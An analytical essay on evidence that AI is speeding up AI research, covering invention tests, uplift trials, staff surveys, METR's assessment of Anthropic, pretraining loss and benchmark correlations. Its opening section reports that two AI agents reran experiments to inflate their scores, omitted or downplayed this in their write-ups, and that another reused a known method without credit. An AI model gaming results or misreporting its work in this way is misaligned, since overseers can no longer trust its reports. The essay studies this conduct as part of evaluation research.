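Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised AI chip to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI cut off their internet access so they couldn't look up Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the technique humans had invented. An agent's result is the share of SDPO's gain over the existing technique that its own method achieves. If the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of the gain.

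Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A company that counted its models' own reports of success would have recorded two inventions when there were none. Internal productivity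 data could contain the same error if nobody checks the work.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only limitation.

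InnovationEval has so far used a single human technique, and a different one might have suited the agents better. Fable 5's results may also understate what AI can do, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Answering an unpublished research question

Kirgis and colleagues left the goal more open. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

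The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, more money for experiments and full web access. The personas paper's author gave the agent's work 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other paper's author gave 1, a "strong reject". One agent tried a few unsuccessful detection methods and concluded that no method of that type could work, which the paper's author called "a huge leap".

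The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People stepped in only to deal with logistical problems, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before seeing any results, nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

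The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and both authors said they resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't have been conclusive. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

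Two papers are far too few to estimate how often AI can do research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the result didn't depend on one model or set of tools. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, it failed in much the same ways, except that it used up its model budget in just over two days.

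Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not hide failed experiments or invent results, possibly because they had a different goal. Epoch AI asked its agents to raise a number, which is easy to do by rerunning an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers, and the agents' reviewers objected to weak evidence.

Other recent tests had similar results. FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, gives agents 12 hours and leaves them to design their own experiments and measures of success. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that all five models tested fell short of the target. The gap may not be limited to research. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two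 with the highest ECI scores.

### Do the scores overstate research ability, or is engineering enough?

The simplest explanation for all this is that task scores overstate research ability because the tasks are well specified. Agents in RE-Bench start with a defined problem and criteria for progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations did well at the parts of research that resemble RE-Bench and badly at the rest. If this explanation is right, a model could saturate every engineering suite and still be unable to run a research project, so its scores would be a poor reason to expect dangerous capabilities to arrive sooner.

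Clark draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. He argues that AI has automated a major component of AI research, and that this speeds up everyone in the field, whether or not AI can have original ideas. Most of the AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had already predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate their field.

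GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why both views are plausible. It recovered 15% of one human invention, but it also helped OpenAI train a smaller model, and OpenAI said this help saved its researchers several weeks. In that project, though, the researchers could supply the judgment that Sol lacked. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about Sol's capabilities and risks doesn't mention this work.

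How far engineering alone can take research depends on how much of research is engineering. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes to engineering, and suppose AI makes that part k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If engineering takes 60% of a research project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. Making engineering ten times as fast raises this to about 2.2. Even if engineering took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work takes as long as before. So engineering skill could double the pace of research but add very little beyond that.

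The formula could be too pessimistic because it assumes that people will keep doing research in the same way. Faster engineering might let them test ten mediocre ideas in the time that one good idea used to take. The formula could also be too optimistic about current models. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could get experiments to run, but Epoch AI's agents failed to make SDPO work properly even when given the method. Making a method perform well is a separate skill from getting code to run, and many engineering suites don't test it at this level.

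I think the evidence favours a combination of the two readings.

 

High engineering scores are good evidence that AI can take over a large part of the work, but poor evidence that it can run a project without people. They support a forecast of moderately faster progress, but not of progress that keeps accelerating.

The most useful data for deciding between these readings would be the pace of research at a company after its engineering tests have saturated. If engineering ability is enough, the pace should rise well above its earlier level, and perhaps keep rising as people reorganise their work around experiments that are easier to run. If the scores overstate how much AI can speed up research, the pace should rise a little and then level off while people wait for better ideas and judgment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but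 not yet twice as fast, which is compatible with either reading.

Breaking research into its component tasks would show where any remaining delay comes from. Epoch AI has drafted such a breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If research speeds up while the ratings for choosing questions and interpreting results stay low, the speedup is coming from engineering. If researchers instead spend a growing share of their time on those tasks and overall progress barely changes, the engineering scores were a poor measure of AI's ability to speed up research.

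It is also useful to check whether new methods come from people or from AI agents. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible and publish each improvement. In October 2024, the record time fell by 21% with Muon, a new training algorithm that people had developed through original research. AI agents have since beaten a human baseline on a version of this task by searching through large numbers of settings. If agents begin to develop methods as original as Muon, and other researchers adopt those methods for much larger models, it will be harder to argue that agents are skilled only at well-specified tasks.

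Evaluators could also run engineering suites and open research tests on the same series of models, to see whether gains on one predict later gains on the other. Engineering scores are now close to their ceiling and open research scores are close to zero, so both vary too little between models for a relationship to be easy to detect. Projects of intermediate difficulty would work better, such as a research question where a person has chosen the data but the agent has to choose the experiments.

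## Checking uplift studies and internal productivity data

A high score on machine-learning tasks doesn't establish how much faster people work with the model. Uplift studies and company records are more direct evidence because they concern real work. But both depend on a comparison with the same work done without AI, and that comparison gets harder to make as AI gets more useful.

### METR's trials with software developers

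A randomised trial is the most reliable way to make the comparison. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. In its account of a later trial, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

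The slowdown occurred with AI tools from early 2025, which are long out of date. The mistaken belief about it still matters, because most later evidence about uplift comes from asking people. These professionals were judging work they had just done, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR started the second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). AI was probably helping by then, but METR calls the data only very weak evidence for how much it helped.

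The control group had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

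Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the whole list takes 68 hours instead of 100. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no effect from AI.

As AI becomes more useful, participants hold back more of these tasks. An uplift trial of this design could therefore keep producing the same figure while the true effect grew, which would make it useless as an early warning. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks. If researchers chose the tasks, participants could not hold any back, but the results would depend on whether the chosen tasks resembled real work.

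### What people report about their own work

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they were producing, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

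Speed and value can differ widely because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends one day on an analysis that would have taken two days by hand, and another day on an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten. The researcher has done twelve days of work in two, a sixfold speed-up. But they would never have built the dashboard by hand, and it is worth only half a day of ordinary work. The two days therefore produced two and a half days' worth of value, or 1.25 times as much as two ordinary days. The increase in value better reflects how much faster research is going, although people find it harder to estimate.

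Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Respondents also estimated an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial.

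Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have produced higher uplift estimates from fewer respondents. *wunan's Shortform* describes an earlier Anthropic document in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people, the median was 4. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each.

METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which is 6% of a sample of 16. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that outsiders could not have caught the mistake because Anthropic published only a summary. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It also objected that Anthropic's argument focused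 on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before replacing anyone. That omission is more serious for an early warning than the miscount.

People also disagree about what a fourfold uplift would mean. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a demanding definition. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees had something weaker in mind, such as how long their current tasks would take without AI.

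As AI makes more low-value work quick to do, people will do more of it, and surveys of reported speed will exaggerate the gain in value by a growing factor. A rise from 4 to 8 in such a survey might reflect a much smaller rise in useful research. If the factor stayed constant, the survey could still work as a warning, because the trend would be right.

### What eight times as much code implies

Company records don't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this could mean for research in a July 2026 note, though some colleagues disagree with it.

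Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else. If β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and M is the factor by which their code output has grown, the uplift is

U = M^β

If coding takes up half of work time and AI increases code output eightfold, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, assuming AI speeds up nothing except coding.

If coding is half of someone's job and they do it eight times as fast, the earlier formula for faster engineering gives an uplift of only about 1.8. The formula assumes that people keep coding and other work in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, code output could at most double, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. An eightfold rise in code output therefore requires researchers to have changed how they work, so that they now write code where they would once have done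 something else, or nothing. Kwa tried a range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work, and the uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9.

The estimated uplift depends much more on what the code is worth. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a value near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps more with unimportant code, the uplift is then only about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they barely need, perhaps in some cases because writing code with AI is fun. Kwa's examples of barely needed code from METR include a program that draws a map of a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for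 one quick check.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so most of the later growth must have another cause. After allowing for all this, Kwa estimates that coding agents raise productivity by a factor of about 2.5.

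Anthropic could settle part of the argument by having reviewers grade the usefulness of a sample of old and new code without knowing when each piece was written. Without such a check, lines of code have much the same weakness as reported speed, because both rise when people do more work of little value.

### From faster work to faster progress

When researchers work four times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than four times. They still have to wait for experiments to run, and working faster doesn't give them more chips to run experiments on. Part of AI progress also comes from training models with more computing power.

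The usual calculation accounts for these limits one at a time. Let u be the labour speed-up and a the weight of labour in software research, with experiments having weight 1 − a. If computing power for experiments grows as it would have without the speed-up, software progress is u^a times as fast. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a is 1/2, and a fourfold labour speed-up doubles the pace of software progress.

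If software supplies a share w of total progress, and AI doesn't affect the growth of training compute, the overall pace becomes

P = w × u^a + (1 − w)

If w is one half, doubling software progress raises the overall pace to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5, or 1.5 times. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold uplift, then, its models would be improving only 1.5 times as fast. This helps explain how Anthropic could report that survey result and also state, in April 2026, that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. On the same assumptions, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 gives an overall pace of about 1.3 times, and the value figures from METR's survey would give 1.1 to 1.2 times if they applied to AI researchers.

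People disagree about how close Anthropic is to a doubling partly because some calculations stop at the speed of research and others continue to the overall pace of progress. Kwa uses weights suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and concludes that a labour speed-up of about 3.5 times would double the speed of research and development. That calculation has no separate step for training compute. If software accounts for only half of total progress, doubling the speed of research raises the overall pace to 1.5 times its previous level, so a company could double its research speed well before it doubles its overall pace.

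The formula also treats labour and experiments as partial substitutes at any scale. Faster researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and get more from the same chips, but beyond some point extra labour may add nothing because every chip is already in use. The forward calculation would then overstate the effect of a very large labour speed-up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the overall pace of improvement first and look for the cause afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models had been improving, including models the public had never used.

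METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work. Developers do, however, give it access and free use of their models.

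METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, its scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and attributes the increase to recent unreleased models.

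When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration would be an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so pooling the companies would distort the comparison.

These differences affect how much time there is to prepare for a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer expects one to arrive in 12 months at the old pace. At 1.1 times that pace, the developer has almost 11 months and hardly needs to change its plans. At 1.4 times, the capability arrives in about eight and a half months, and at 1.9 times, in just over six.

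METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain about the share. Applied to the 1.9 estimate, 80% would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

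Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the public evidence, but METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

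The assessment is the best available evidence for the causal route, but the published part adds little to a forecast. The AECI is a general capability index, so anyone who extrapolates its recent trend has already taken the 1.9 into account. The new information is the attribution of the acceleration to AI, but the case for it is in the redacted part. If AI is causing the acceleration, each better model should raise the pace again, and a forecast based on the current trend will underestimate progress. If the cause was a one-time event, the pace may hold steady or fall back.

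METR, which also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If the overall pace has doubled while training compute grows at the same rate as before, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to make up the whole difference. In the formula above, the figure is 3 if software supplies half of total progress and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds.

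Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The calculation weights labour and experiments equally, so the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.

The true figure today may be higher still. Each improvement to an algorithm tends to be harder to find than the last, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. To keep progress at double the old pace, AI has to help researchers more and more. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, AI speeds up labour by a factor of about 10. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

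This close agreement is weaker support than it looks because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, as a calculation from METR's ranges shows. The table is based on the assumptions that software supplies half of total progress and that AI causes all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Software pace required | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|---|
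| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | AECI estimate with all developers included | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | AECI estimate for Anthropic | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 5.0 | 25 |

The labour speed-up could be anything from under 3 to 25, so almost any self-report would fall within that range. Kwa's 2.5 would match the top row about as well as the staff's 12 matches Cotra's 10.

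Kwa's estimate describes the second quarter of 2026, and the fourfold survey result comes from March. Even the survey figure is well short of the 7.8 that the table requires. Uplift may have risen quickly over the summer, as the growth in code output suggests it could, but that can't have caused the previous winter's improvements, which are part of the 1.9 trend for the whole year from October 2025. Something besides AI assistance probably accounts for a good part of the early acceleration, as METR suspects, or else the spring estimates of uplift were too low.

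### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

A LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist, suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that this something could be reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length. The ECI of the best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but the change appeared only in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, and the new slope looks much like the one OpenAI had reached earlier. Nobody credited the first change to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. On this view, Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

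If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration was a one-off, and an alarm based on it would be false. Anthropic's pace should now settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless something else slows it. METR may have seen evidence that rules out nostalgebraist's simpler explanation, but it can't publish that evidence.

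Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The points fit quite well if Anthropic's score jumped when it introduced its larger Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. Making a model larger is a familiar way to raise its score, so the jump wouldn't require any speed-up in research. The acceleration after the jump is still substantial on this reading, but smaller than METR's main estimate. Choosing between a jump and a change of slope is partly a statistical problem because there are so few models.

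Both objections are about what caused the acceleration, and company records could help identify the cause. If AI assistance is responsible, teams that use it heavily should have sped up more than teams that use it little, and the timing of the speedups should match the dates when staff got access to each new model. Anthropic has the records to check this, and METR may already have looked at some of them.

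### Pretraining loss

Benchmark scores describe finished models, whereas pretraining loss describes an earlier stage of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a text of N pieces, or tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

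In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that the varied methods used to build modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

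In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's scores on the ECI, a general index, show no clear break to match this sevenfold change in one internal measure, though the change seems like a far more dramatic warning than anything in the AECI. In a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. So far, the sevenfold change is not good evidence that AI progress has sped up sevenfold.

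The change may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI released that model almost exactly when the line bends. A company that fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated ideas and finally used the chips it had been acquiring would see loss fall steeply, even if people had done all the research. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone shows otherwise.

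Measurement problems could contribute too. OpenAI calculated the loss on a small set of its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code than older ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It's unclear whether the figures correct for this, and the correction can be large. If a model's total loss on a passage is 18, its average loss per token is 0.90 when the passage has 20 tokens and 0.72 when it has 25, although the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead avoids the problem.

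The measure's largest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is vastly more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another pair, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so someone tracking only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

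In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models to estimate how much progress the loss leaves out. He fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Someone who tracked loss alone would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress. Results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes OpenAI's choice of code look less worrying. Companies with closed models may divide their efforts differently, though.

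Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve along with objections to Pachocki's plan. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it to limit how far companies may go. He argues that loss ignores the capability that reinforcement learning adds, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica also cites Kaplan's point that companies held back by a cap could spend the time looking for better training methods.

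Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss could be manipulated. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Nobody has a reason to build such a model while loss is only a research measurement, but a company would have one if a high loss let it keep training. A company could also skew staff surveys and code counts in its favour if a threshold depended on them.

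Even a perfect record of loss would be a limited warning of other dangers, because loss describes a model's general strength, and the strength at which a particular ability appears is known only afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but a loss in that range doesn't show what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale. A developer could know its next model's loss in advance and still have to test the finished model to find out whether it could break into a network or help someone grow a virus.

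## Testing whether AI research scores move with other capabilities

The shared-ability route predicts that a model that is good at AI research will usually be good at hacking too. Several groups already collect benchmark scores that can help check this.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category, then measured the rank correlation between each pair, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on a second coding benchmark would.

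The shared-ability route predicts this kind of result, but none of the categories covers hacking or biological weapons. The individual figures are also uncertain, because some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Comparing models released years apart causes a larger problem. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI warns that such wide spans inflate correlations and gives METR's time horizons as an example. Of the measures in this set, time horizons come closest to measuring AI research ability, so their correlations with other benchmarks matter most here, but those correlations are among the least trustworthy.

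### Two years of models or one quarter

A worked example shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose an analyst has AI research and cyber scores for models released over eight quarters. The average score on each test rises by 6 points a quarter. Within a quarter, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the correlation between the two scores is only 0.2.

Let B be the variance of the quarterly averages and W the variance within a quarter. If both are the same for the two tests, the correlation across all the models is

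r = (B + 0.2 × W) / (B + W)

Eight averages spaced 6 points apart have a variance of 189, and W is 8² = 64. The correlation across the two years is therefore 201.8/253, or about 0.8, nearly all of it because both averages rose.

Suppose two models come out in the same quarter, and one scores 16 points higher on AI research. An analyst who relies on the two-year correlation would expect its cyber score to be about 13 points higher, or more than six months of ordinary progress. The correlation within a quarter implies a difference of about 3 points, or roughly seven weeks of progress. A developer who used the 13-point figure might rush to add safeguards for a model that was barely better at hacking than its rivals.

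The second figure matters for a warning because everyone already knows a model's release date. In this example, the release quarter alone accounts for 75% of the variation in cyber scores, and the AI research score alone accounts for 64%. Together they account for 76%, so the incremental validity of the AI research score over the release quarter is one percentage point.

Comparing models released within a short period can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. If the models have nearly the same ability, small errors in the scores can change their ranking. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The two skills may be nearly independent, but only fairly recent models have MMLU-Pro scores, and those models may differ too little on HumanEval for any relationship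 to show up.

### How factor analysis works

Correlations between pairs don't show whether one ability lies behind all the benchmarks. Researchers use factor analysis to look for such an ability.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns and look for a single hidden quantity, the general factor, that would explain as much of the correlation as possible. The model is

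z(m, b) = λ_b × g_m + e(m, b)

where z is model m's rescaled score on benchmark b, g_m is the model's level on the general factor, and e is whatever the factor doesn't explain. The loading, λ_b, is how strongly the benchmark follows the factor.

If one factor explains everything that the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the measured correlation is 0.85, they share something else, and a second factor may be needed. Researchers run the same analysis on tables of random numbers to avoid mistaking chance for a factor, and they keep a factor only if it explains more variation than one from random numbers usually would.

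Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis, but it summarises all the variation in the table, including variation found in only one benchmark. Factor analysis is meant to isolate the variation that benchmarks share.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied both methods to a public leaderboard from July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, with the same model at two reasoning settings counting as two configurations. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

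The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, while the largest component in random tables of the same size rarely explains more than about 15%. The second component in the real data explained about 8%, which is less than chance alone could produce. On this evidence, one dimension describes most of the differences between models.

Other studies also find a general factor, but they differ on its size. In Krakauer's data, the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half, using the much larger but less complete table of scores behind the ECI, with estimates filling the gaps. These percentages depend so much on the choice of models and benchmarks that comparing them shows little.

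The general factor also describes only the abilities that the benchmarks test. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across 156 models and 10 standard benchmarks. They also gave some models versions of psychological tests designed for people, such as completing visual patterns and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without notice. Scores on these tests rose with general capability, but the tests also measured something the standard benchmarks missed. Helping a novice in a laboratory could similarly depend on abilities that no benchmark in the table covers.

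### Removing the effect of release date

Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then fitted a line predicting each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracted the predictions from the actual scores, and repeated the factor analysis on the remainders. In a three-factor version, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

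That drop of 14.9 points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a substantial effect, and its 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The size of the date effect is therefore uncertain, but a strong general factor remains in both versions. Krakauer's results are similar. After he removed the time trend, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

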